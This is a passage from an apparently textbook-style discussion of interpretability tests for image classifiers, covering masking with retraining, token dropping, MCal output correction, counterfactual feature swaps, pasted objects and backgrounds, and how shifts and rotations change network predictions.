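If masked images confuse a network because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on some. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) uses this idea to test attribution methods. Its test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every image by their attributions and replaces the highest-ranked share with a constant value. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the removed pixels carried information that was missing from the remaining ones. Many popular methods identified important pixels no better than a random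 ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine several attribution maps, did better.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and share of pixels removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 networks. It used the small images of CIFAR-10 because that many training runs on ImageNet were not feasible. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so training 120 at that rate would take about 100 days.

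A more basic limitation for what-if analysis is that the retrained network is a different network. Suppose every input contains the same clue twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the original network uses only x₁, so removing x₁ ruins its predictions. A network trained without x₁ learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate. ROAR would rate x₁ as unimportant because the task can be done without it, even though the original network relies on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

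ROAR scores can also improve when an attribution map has gained no information about how the network decides. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps without using the network or the data, and the scores often improved. They attribute this to a bias toward spatially blurry masks, which also appeared in a variant called ROAD.

Jain and colleagues tried a form of retraining that takes less compute. They retrained each network once, on images with a random half of the patches removed. The ResNet's predictions then changed much less often when they masked parts of an image. The transformer behaved almost the same as before, so they see no need to retrain transformers that can drop tokens. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that training on altered images still doesn't stop a network from relying on the shape of the mask.

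Retraining therefore makes most sense before deployment. If developers train a network with masked images from the start and deploy it, the network they test is the one people use. For a network already in use, a retrained copy can suggest hypotheses, but its results may not hold for the original.

### Leaving the region out

Dropping tokens needs no retraining and no replacement value, but it works only on architectures that accept a variable number of tokens. It also removes only whole patches. If a region cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so they remove slightly more than the region. Because a token cannot be partially removed, the method does not work with searches that adjust a mask gradually.

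Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the colour and shape of the mask. This is certain for colour but less clear for shape, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes, and the missing positions still form the shape of the removed object, such as a dog.

They designed a counterpart for convolutional networks called layer masking. At every layer, the procedure fills a narrow border inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring unmasked values, so that the filters don't meet a sharp edge. It then applies the layer, discards whatever depends only on masked positions, and passes an updated mask to the next layer. The average near the end of the network counts only the unmasked positions. With half of the patches removed, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Layer masking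 works on individual pixels, but it requires rewriting the network's layers, and transformers remained more robust.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use token dropping to detect when a model relies on the wrong parts of an image. They drop each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. Then they compare tokens inside and outside a box that human annotators have drawn around the object. One score divides the average fall outside the box by the average fall inside, and another does the same with the largest falls. Kang and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. If the average fall is 0.001 outside the box and 0.002 inside, the first score is 0.5. If the largest fall outside is 0.06, from a token on a watermark, and the largest inside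 is 0.03, the second score is 2.

Both scores were computed for three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On the 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the score based on the largest fall averaged 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. This score also revealed watermarks that influenced the label and, in mammograms, identified cases where a network had relied on tissue outside the breast.

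The score based on the largest fall can mislead when objects are small. If the box covered 20 of the 196 tokens and influence were spread at random, the largest fall would be outside the box about 90% of the time. For the supervised network, the average score was 0.88 for the smallest boxes and 0.51 for the largest. Kang and colleagues conclude that the score detects spurious correlations more effectively when objects are small, but the larger number of tokens outside the box could explain part of the difference. "Ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar", all tiny objects, had the highest scores in all three networks. The researchers warn that the scores measure reliance on anything outside the box, so a high score may reflect legitimate context or a badly drawn box.

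This test, like any that removes one region at a time, also misses duplicated evidence, such as a watermark that stays recognisable when any single token is missing.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network and the masks alone and correct the outputs instead. Their method, MCal, takes the logits for a masked input x′ and applies an affine transformation, which multiplies them by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

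$$R(f(x'))=W f(x')+b$$

Here f(x′) stands for all the logits, not just one tracked output. To choose W and b, MCal collects many pairs of a clean input x and a masked copy x′, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[-\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Wf(x')+b\big)_{\hat y(x)}\right]$$

where ŷ(x) is the label that the network gave to the clean input. The loss is small when the corrected output for the masked copy assigns a high probability to that label. True labels play no part. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

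The correction has m² + m parameters for m classes, or 20 for four classes. Fitting it for 5,000 steps took at most five seconds. With 1,000 classes, it has about a million parameters and can overfit, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large values or restricting W to its diagonal. They also recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, since bias usually grows with the share of the input that is missing.

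They tested MCal on eight medical datasets. For images, they used a vision transformer and blacked out patches. For exam questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with a placeholder. For tables, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and replaced values with column averages. The table gives the KL divergence, so lower is better. "Built-in removal" means hiding patches or words from the attention layers, or using XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

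| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in removal | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
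| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets. The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, though, because its figures are averages over a set of corrections, each fitted to one masking rate, while a single retrained network handled all the rates. When Sridhar and colleagues used the same correction for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining.

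The built-in methods did surprisingly badly. XGBoost's handling of missing values more than doubled the divergence on two of the three tables, and hiding patches from the transformer barely helped with medical images. The transformer result seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found that dropping tokens removed the drift on ImageNet. This may be partly because medical datasets often have a default answer such as "healthy", which a network should give more often when it no longer sees the tumour. In the earlier example of the perfect detector, this alone produced a divergence of 0.13, so a lower figure in the table is not always better.

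### Does MCal hide real sensitivity?

MCal's loss function uses the clean label as the target even when the mask has covered the evidence for it. If a mask hides the whole tumour, the target is still "tumour". MCal could therefore make a network look less sensitive to the tumour than it is.

Suppose a network labels 100 of 200 clean scans "tumour". After masking, it gives each scan log-odds of "tumour" of either −1 or −3, so it labels all of them "healthy".

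| Masked scans | Log-odds | Labelled "tumour" when clean | Probability of "tumour", uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1 | 54 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 140 | −3 | 46 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The best correction multiplies the log-odds by 1.46 and adds 3.65, which makes the corrected probabilities equal the shares of scans the network originally labelled "tumour" (54/60 and 46/140).

Suppose a scan has an original probability of 0.95. Covering the tumour lowers the log-odds to −3, while covering healthy tissue, as a control, lowers them to −1. Without the correction, the probability falls by 0.90 for the tumour and 0.68 for the control. With the correction, it falls by 0.62 and 0.05. MCal removes almost a third of the tumour's apparent effect, as the objection predicts, but it also makes the difference between the tumour and the control much clearer.

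In this example the correction cannot change the order of two masked inputs, because it applies the same increasing function to both. So a test that ranks the region against controls at the same masking rate gives the same result with or without the correction. With more classes, W can combine the logits in ways that change the order, so the correction can change the test's result.

Sridhar and colleagues do not answer the objection, and their two measures of explanation quality cannot settle it. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the top-ranked features remain, and sensitivity is the fall when those features are missing. They count lower values of both as improvements, but a correction that pulls every masked prediction back towards the clean one would lower both regardless of how good the ranking was. Their appendix also describes high sensitivity as a sign that the features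 were critical to the prediction, so a lower value is not clearly an improvement.

Their accuracy results are more reassuring, because the corrected networks were at least as accurate as the uncorrected ones on masked inputs. This suggests that MCal recovers usable evidence as well as restoring the overall frequencies. But accuracy doesn't show what happens when a mask removes the decisive evidence. One could test this by training a network to rely on a known mark, covering the mark, and checking whether the corrected output still falls.

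The researchers also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on selected exam questions. In one question about a drug's side effects, the word "hematuria" gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. This change seems medically sensible, but they say that experts need to check it and that faithfulness needs further testing.

A what-if test that uses MCal should report the drop with and without the correction, for both the region and its controls. Fitting the correction only on masks that leave the relevant object visible may also help. The clean label is then a reasonable target for every pair, and the correction is not trained to restore a prediction whose evidence is masked. This variant needs annotations of where the evidence is, and Sridhar and colleagues did not test it.

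## Substituting part of another input

Substitution replaces a region of the input with material from a distractor, another input that the network assigns to a different class. Nullifying the region with a black or blurred patch tests whether the network's prediction depends on the region's content, but it cannot show why the network predicted one class rather than the other, because the patch belongs to neither.

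Suppose a network labels a bird "crested auklet", and replacing its beak with a red-faced cormorant's changes the label to "red-faced cormorant". The beak is then one of the parts the network uses to tell these two species apart. An ordinary attribution map might also highlight the crown and neck, even if they look similar in both species.

### Using each input as the other's baseline

i-Algebra has an operator for comparing two inputs from different classes without pasting anything by hand. Zhang and colleagues call it anti-join. It returns two attribution maps:

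$$x \diamond x'=\big(\phi(x;x',f),\ \phi(x';x,f)\big)$$

The second item in each bracket is the baseline, so the first map explains x using x′ as the baseline instead of the usual black image, and its entries add up to f(x) − f(x′). A related operator, join, takes a weighted average of the ordinary maps of two inputs of the same class, so it compares each input with a neutral baseline, not with the other input.

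The three-feature function from the worked example, f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃, shows the difference. The input x = (1, 1, 2) gives an output of 5, and x′ = (2, 0, 2) gives an output of 4.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map of x, with baseline zero | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Map of x with x′ as the baseline | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Map of x′ with x as the baseline | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Drop in f(x) when only this feature comes from x′ | −3 | 2 | 0 |

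The third feature adds 2 to the output, but it gets zero in the anti-join because both inputs have the same value there. The last row, which is what pasting measures, differs from the second because pasting changes one feature while keeping the others at their values from x, whereas the anti-join averages over every mixture of the two inputs.

The two anti-join maps in the table are exact negatives of each other. This always happens when both maps explain the same output, because swapping the inputs reverses every step in the Shapley calculation. The second map adds information only if it explains a different output, for example when each map explains the class predicted for its own input.

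Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for one input and two networks, f and f′, that averages f(x_{I∪{i}}) − f′(x_I). If the networks' outputs differ, this formula can give credit to a feature that neither network uses. Subtracting one network's ordinary map from the other's avoids this problem.

For photographs, the main limitation of the anti-join is that it compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other image. If two birds face in opposite directions, it compares a beak with a patch of sky. Someone who pastes a region can avoid this by copying the beak from one image to the matching place on the bird in the other.

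### A search for the fewest swaps

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, automated the choice of what to replace and what to replace it with. They split a convolutional network into two parts. The first part, F, turns an image into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers that describes one area of the image. The second part, g, turns the grid into class probabilities. If I is the original image (the query) and I′ is the distractor, the edited grid is

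$$F^*=(1-a)\circ F(I)+a\circ P\,F(I')$$

Here a contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The goal is to change the prediction with as few replacements as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so the algorithm makes one swap at a time:

1. Choose a rival class and a distractor that the network assigns to it.
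2. Compute both grids. For bird photographs, each had 7 by 7 cells.
3. Replace one query cell with one distractor cell, run g, and record the probability of the rival class. Do this for every pair of cells, which takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials.
4. Keep the swap that gives the rival class the highest probability.
5. Repeat with the remaining cells until the rival class overtakes the original one.

This greedy search may make more swaps than necessary. Suppose the rival's score is 3 points behind. Swap A raises it by 1.5 points, while B and C each raise it by 1 point alone but by 4 together. The search picks A first and then still needs both B and C, so it makes three swaps when B and C would have been enough.

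Goyal and colleagues checked the method on artificial images that contained a single shape in one of nine cells, so the right answer was known. It found the correct cells every time. On other data, it needed the following numbers of swaps:

| Images | Cells in the grid | Average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 16 | 1.46 |
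| Birds, random rival species | 49 | 7.4 |
| Birds, rival species with similar attributes | 49 | 5.3 |

The last two rows make sense, since turning a bird into a similar species should take fewer changes. Comparisons between datasets are less meaningful. The network for Sanskrit characters was only 66.8% accurate, so many of its predictions may have been easy to overturn.

The researchers also measured how much the most important location in the query depended on the distractor. Different distractor images from the same species led to the same location 78% of the time, compared with 42% for distractors from different species. Disagreement between species is reasonable, because an auklet may differ from a cormorant in its beak and from another species in its wings. Disagreement within a species is more of a concern for a single test, because the choice of photograph alone can change the answer.

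The method can also help explain a mistake. One network mislabelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird in a photograph where the red wing spot was hard to see. When the distractor came from the correct class, the search copied a red spot from it into the photograph.

### Why swapping features differs from swapping pixels

Each cell in a late layer draws on an area of the image that overlaps its neighbours' areas. Moving a cell therefore moves a summary of that area, including some of its surroundings, without the visible edge that pasting pixels creates. Pasting pixels also changes every cell whose area includes part of the pasted region.

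Goyal and colleagues show composite photographs only to illustrate their swaps. The network's decision changed when the grid was edited, but it might not change if the network were given the composite. Swapping features avoids seams, but the input may still be unfamiliar because there may be no real photograph that produces the edited grid. The result also depends on the layer at which the tester splits the network.

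To make a claim about photographs, the tester should run the composite through the whole network. If the label also changes in that test, the conclusion does not depend on the feature swap. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the later layers.

### Matching parts and using more distractors

The search has no notion of anatomy. In one of the bird photographs, it replaced the head with the distractor's long legs. To prevent such swaps, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a second term to the score of each swap:

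$$\log g_{c'}(F^*)+\lambda \log s(i,j)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the rival class c′. The second rewards swaps between query cell i and distractor cell j if the two cells seem to show the same part. A separate network, trained without labels, supplies the similarity s, and λ sets the weight of s. The method also searches several distractor images at once. It uses the class that the network most often confuses with the original class as the rival.

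They tested each change separately on bird photographs with a VGG-16 network:

| Method | Swaps that match the same body part | Average number of swaps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, but trying only the most similar pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

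Part matching makes the swaps easier to understand but requires more of them, because it rules out some that would have had a larger effect. The fall from 5.5 to 3.9 therefore comes from the additional distractors. On dog photographs, the full method needed slightly more swaps than the original (6.6 versus 6.3).

Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the second network helps choose the swaps but does not influence how the classifier responds to them. This is true of each swap, but the choice of swaps still affects what the tester learns. If replacing a head with legs changes the classifier's prediction, that may be a fault worth knowing about, and part matching tends to hide it.

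*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) restricts the search further by allowing swaps only within the animal's outline and starting with the cells that score highest on an attribution map. On birds with a ResNet-50, this took 3.0 swaps on average, compared with 3.5 for the original method and 3.2 for Vandenhende and colleagues' method.

Ruling out cells cannot reduce the smallest possible number of swaps, so the gain must come from a better search or different settings. For example, the weight on part similarity was 0.1 instead of 0.4, and a lower weight tends to reduce the number of swaps. A search confined to the animal's outline also can never reveal that the classifier relies on the background.

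### Generating the replacement

A generative model can create the replacement instead of copying it from a distractor. Many such methods can change any part of the image, which makes the result hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) shows an example in which a method turned a "jay" into a "bulbul". The method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered.

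Their own method changes only a region fixed in advance. The generative model starts from a noisy version of the region and removes the noise step by step, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. Unlike ordinary inpainting, which extends the surroundings into the region, this method generates realistic content intended to change the label. The region can come from an attribution map, from software that outlines an object named in a text prompt, or from the user's drawing.

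With regions from attribution maps, the method changed 94.7% to 100% of the labels, depending on the settings and the pair of classes. The researchers also tried irregular shapes matched to photographs at random. Shapes covering 10% to 20% of the image still changed 87.6% to 96.9% of the labels, and those covering 20% to 30% changed at least 92.2%.

Sobieski and colleagues present these figures to show that the method is versatile. The figures also show that a changed label proves little about the original prediction. Because nothing outside the region changed, the new content must have caused the new label. But if a random region works almost as well, success in the chosen region is weak evidence that the classifier relied on that region for its original prediction. In one photograph, giving a cat either a tiger's paws or a tiger's snout was enough to produce the label "tiger". A fair test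 would generate content in control regions of the same size and compare how often the label changes and how large an edit is needed.

### Pasted objects

Substitution can also test whether the rest of a scene affects how a network interprets an object. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs. They then ran object detectors, which are networks that draw a labelled box around each object they find, on the edited images. When they moved an elephant around a living room, the detector missed it in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. The detector's output for other objects also changed, even where the elephant did not touch them. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

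They then moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes was below 0.5. By this measure, 20.6% of positions were affected, but only 4.5% were when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered any of the originally detected objects. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering those objects, although some occurred at a distance.

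The detectors had not been trained on images of elephants in living rooms, which might have explained their errors, so the researchers also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. Detectors still made errors, such as labeling a cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television. This makes unfamiliar combinations of objects a less likely explanation, but the copied objects still had sharp edges, which might also have caused errors.

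Another cause may lie outside the network. Detectors usually discard boxes that overlap a more confident one. If a pasted object removes one box, a discarded box can reappear, which may cause further changes across the image. Tests of a detector should therefore record its raw scores as well as the final boxes.

In one case, the researchers altered parts of an image to find out why a detector had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not correct the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat did. When they added random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The detector was therefore mixing the cat's features with those of its surroundings, both inside and outside the box.

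*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found a similar dependence on position in a newer detector, Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt. The study used a generative model to add objects to street scenes, and whether the detector missed them depended more on their location than on what they were. The misses clustered in certain parts of the road even when every added object was a robot.

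### Swapped backgrounds

Pasting an object onto a new background changes two things at once. It removes the evidence in the old background, and it introduces the effects of cutting and pasting. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated them with a control. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "bird" and "vehicle", and placed each object on a background from either a random class or its own class. A ResNet-50 gave these results:

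| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Of the roughly 20 percentage points between the first and last rows, only 6 measure the effect of the background's class. The other 14 are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, so they probably reflect poor cut-outs, visible edges and mismatched scenes. For the five ImageNet-trained networks in the comparison, the effect of the background's class ranged from 6 to 14 points.

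The choice of background matters much more in the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background could make a network label up to 52% of other objects "insect". A tester who used that background would greatly overestimate how much the network depends on backgrounds in general.

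In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the choice between matching and mismatched backgrounds with a graded scale. In a classifier's last layer, each class has its own list of weights, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. To measure the distance between two classes, they averaged the difference between the classes' lists across ten classifiers. They then placed objects on backgrounds taken from images of increasingly distant classes.

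Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 networks the researchers tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a network trained on images with text. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. The trend persisted when the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, the sharpness of its boundary, so seams are unlikely to explain it.

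Two findings limit how far the result applies to a single test. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes related to people, accuracy rose as the distance grew. The curves also had different shapes when the researchers measured distance with text or with WordNet. The steady decline holds for similarity as image classifiers represent it, which may not match a person's idea of an odd combination.

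Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In some of its errors, many image patches still pointed to the correct object even though the final label was wrong. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A changed label alone would make it look as if the network had failed to detect the object, which is another reason to record the scores and compare the interpretations.

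### Evidence from what is absent

Some units in a network respond to the absence of a concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. For example, a unit that supports the class "Irish setter" may respond to a setter's features, and the snout of another breed may suppress it.

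Suppose a neuron's activation is a − b, where a measures setter features and b measures spaniel features. In a photograph of a setter, a is 3 and b is 0, so the activation is 3. Nullifying regions of the photograph can reduce a, but it cannot reveal the role of b, because there are no spaniel features to remove. Pasting in a spaniel's snout might raise b to 2, and if a stayed at 3, the activation would fall to 1.

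To test real networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. Some patches were random, some came from images that activated the unit strongly, and others came from those that activated it least. These are the average activations:

| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
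|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the activation by 2.04, compared with 0.30 for random patches, so the seam and the loss of a corner can explain only a small part of that drop. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, where the least activating patches lowered the activation by 0.10 and random patches by 0.04, and even the most activating patches lowered the average slightly.

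This finding makes swaps like those of Goyal and colleagues harder to interpret. Replacing an auklet's beak with a cormorant's may change the label because the auklet's beak is missing, because the cormorant's beak is present, or for both reasons. Pasting the cormorant's beak elsewhere in the image, while leaving the auklet's own beak visible, helps separate these explanations.

The attribution map can also help, because a pasted region can have a nonzero attribution, unlike a region set to the map's baseline. If the pasted snout has a negative attribution in the map for "Irish setter", the snout is evidence against that class. Hesse and colleagues recommend computing the map for one class on images of other classes and looking for negative values, a similar check that requires no pasting. They warn that noise can also produce negative values, so a negative value alone is not proof.

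In an experiment with skin images, researchers trained networks on data in which every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. They applied a standard remedy, which penalises a network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". Average accuracy was then 77% on images without patches, but only 17% on malignant images with a patch. The networks had apparently learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Masking parts of the original malignant images would not have exposed this, since they contained no patch to mask.

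When the researchers also penalised the use of the patch as evidence against "malignant", accuracy on malignant images with a patch rose to 43%. Average accuracy on images without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Some of the bias evidently remained, since 43% is still far below the 88% for malignant images without a patch, but the researchers regard it as largely removed.

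### Controls for a substitution test

The most useful control is a swap with material from the same class. It introduces seams and differences between photographs similar to those in a swap from another class, but it should not change the correct label. The invented results below are for a photograph of an auklet. The output is the score for "auklet" minus the score for "cormorant", and this difference is 3.0 before any swap. Each row with beaks is an average over 20 distractors.

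| Modification | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the beak with cormorant beaks | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Replace the beak with beaks from other auklets | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Paste cormorant beaks on the water beside the bird | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Paste beaks from other auklets on the water | 2.7 | −0.3 |

The difference of 2.7 between the first two rows is the part of the effect that depends on the species. The last two rows differ by 0.7 even though the original beak is still visible, which suggests that the mere presence of a cormorant's beak shifts the output from "auklet" toward "cormorant". The network may respond less to a beak in an odd place, so that beak's full contribution may be larger than 0.7.

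The control works only if the two sets of distractors are equally good matches. If the other auklets face the same way as the query and the cormorants do not, the difference of 2.7 includes the effect of pose. The same applies to lighting, size and sharpness. The tester should select both sets by the same rules and process them the same way, including any blending at the edges. Cutting out the original beak, processing it and pasting it back shows whether the processing alone changes the output.

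Using many distractors reduces the influence of any one photograph if the tester reports the average and the spread. Reporting only the most successful swap increases that influence, because one of many swaps may succeed by luck, just as one of many tested regions may. A search over several distractors, like that of Vandenhende and colleagues, selects swaps for their success, so the tester should repeat the chosen swap with new distractors from both classes.

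Even careful matching may not remove every difference. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of an unlikely combination from the effect of how well a particular object and scene fit together visually. In the bird example, cormorant photographs might often have darker backgrounds, and some of that background could be copied with each beak. Pasting pieces of background from both sets of photographs, without the beaks, would show how much of the 2.7 the background explains.

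## Scaling, rotating and shifting

A tester can scale, rotate or shift the whole input or just one region to check whether the network still relies on the same evidence afterward. Moving one region requires more controls than transforming the whole input.

### Moving one region leaves a hole

When a whole photograph shifts by ten pixels, every object keeps its neighbours, and pixels disappear or appear only at the edges. Moving only the ball in the photograph of a dog changes three things at once: the ball is in a new position, its old position needs new content, and it covers whatever was at the new position. Filling the old position is a nullification, so the choice of fill matters as much as in any other nullification.

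The control is to fill the hole without moving the ball to a new place, so that the ball simply disappears. Suppose the tracked output is the score for "dog" minus the score for its closest rival, and moving the ball lowers it from 3.0 to 1.8 in three different networks. The control can separate three explanations for the same drop:

| Network | Ball moved | Hole filled, no ball | Likely explanation |
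|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.8 | The ball counts only in its old place |
| B | 1.8 | 0.6 | The moved ball keeps half of its effect |
| C | 1.8 | 3.0 | The ball did not matter in its old place, so the drop comes from the new position or from what the ball now covers |

As a second control for network C, the tester leaves the ball where it was and covers the destination with a ball-sized piece of grass. If the output falls to 1.8 again, the moved ball was covering something there that contributed to the output.

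When an object moves a short distance, its old and new positions overlap. A square object 40 pixels wide that moves 5 pixels to the right uncovers a strip of only 5 by 40 pixels. A cleaner design is to remove the object completely, fill the gap once, and paste the object onto that background at the old position in one image and the new position in the other. Both images then have the same background and cut edges.

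Shrinking an object leaves a ring-shaped hole around it, while enlarging it leaves no hole but covers more of the surroundings. Copying an object to a second place, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, also leaves no hole, but the object then appears twice in the scene.

### How much small shifts and rotations matter

Transforming the whole image leaves no hole in the middle, and researchers have studied it much more. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

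These are worst-case figures. A single random transformation did less harm but could still reduce accuracy by up to 30%. The network's loss also rose and fell irregularly as the angle and shift changed, so a search that followed the gradient often missed the worst case. In a what-if test, the result at 10° may therefore be a poor guide to the result at 12°, and a tester should test a range of angles and report the spread.

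Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel can change the label a network predicts. They tested six networks, three from each of the software packages PyTorch and Keras, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, they cut a square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they placed a small copy of the photograph on a black background and moved the copy by one pixel. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

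| Change | VGG16, PyTorch / Keras | ResNet50, PyTorch / Keras |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cropped square | 6% / 5% | 6% / 14% |
| Move the small copy on black | 18% / 11% | 20% / 29% |

Two networks with the same architecture can evidently differ by a factor of two. Nobody searched for a harmful shift here, so these figures are closer to the results of an ordinary what-if test than Engstrom and colleagues' figures are.

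Azulay and Weiss give two explanations. The first is that convolutional networks repeatedly discard positions to save computation, for example by keeping only every second one. A detector that responds only when an object part is exactly centred may then respond when the part is on an even pixel and miss it on an odd one. The later layers of InceptionResNetV2 keep one position in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

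Their second explanation is that training on randomly cropped photographs teaches invariance only for images similar to the training set. This may be why the small copies on a black background gave worse results, since few training photographs look like that.

Rotation in three dimensions is a harder test because it also reveals new sides of an object. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of familiar objects such as fire trucks. Even for objects that networks readily recognised in their usual pose, the networks misclassified 97% of all poses.

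Vision transformers still have this problem, because a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch they receive. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) shifted ImageNet photographs by whole pixels, wrapping pixels that left one side around to the other. The label predicted by XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, stayed the same 91.4% of the time. The model's accuracy was 82.0% on unshifted images, but 70.9% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every shift of up to six pixels in each direction.

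The redesigned version, which filters out fine detail before discarding positions, kept its label 99.5% of the time and had a worst-case accuracy of 81.3%. Training it took 487 hours instead of 69. Sensitivity to small shifts therefore depends largely on a network's design, but most networks a tester encounters will have it.

### Blur, lost corners and patch grids

A geometric transformation usually changes more than geometry, and each side effect can produce a drop of its own.

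The first is interpolation. Shifting an image by whole pixels or rotating it by a quarter turn only rearranges pixels, but any other shift or angle requires computing new values from neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. With linear interpolation, a half-pixel shift turns a bright line one pixel wide with a value of 1 into a line two pixels wide with values of 0.5. Shifting it back gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This round trip is a useful control because the image is back in its original position, so any change in the output comes from the blur.

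Rotating a square image by 30° crops about 15% of it and leaves the same share of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues padded these gaps with black. They also show misclassified examples in which they placed the image on a larger black canvas to avoid cropping, or filled the gaps with reflections of the image. A tester can measure the effect of black corners by painting the same corners onto the upright image.

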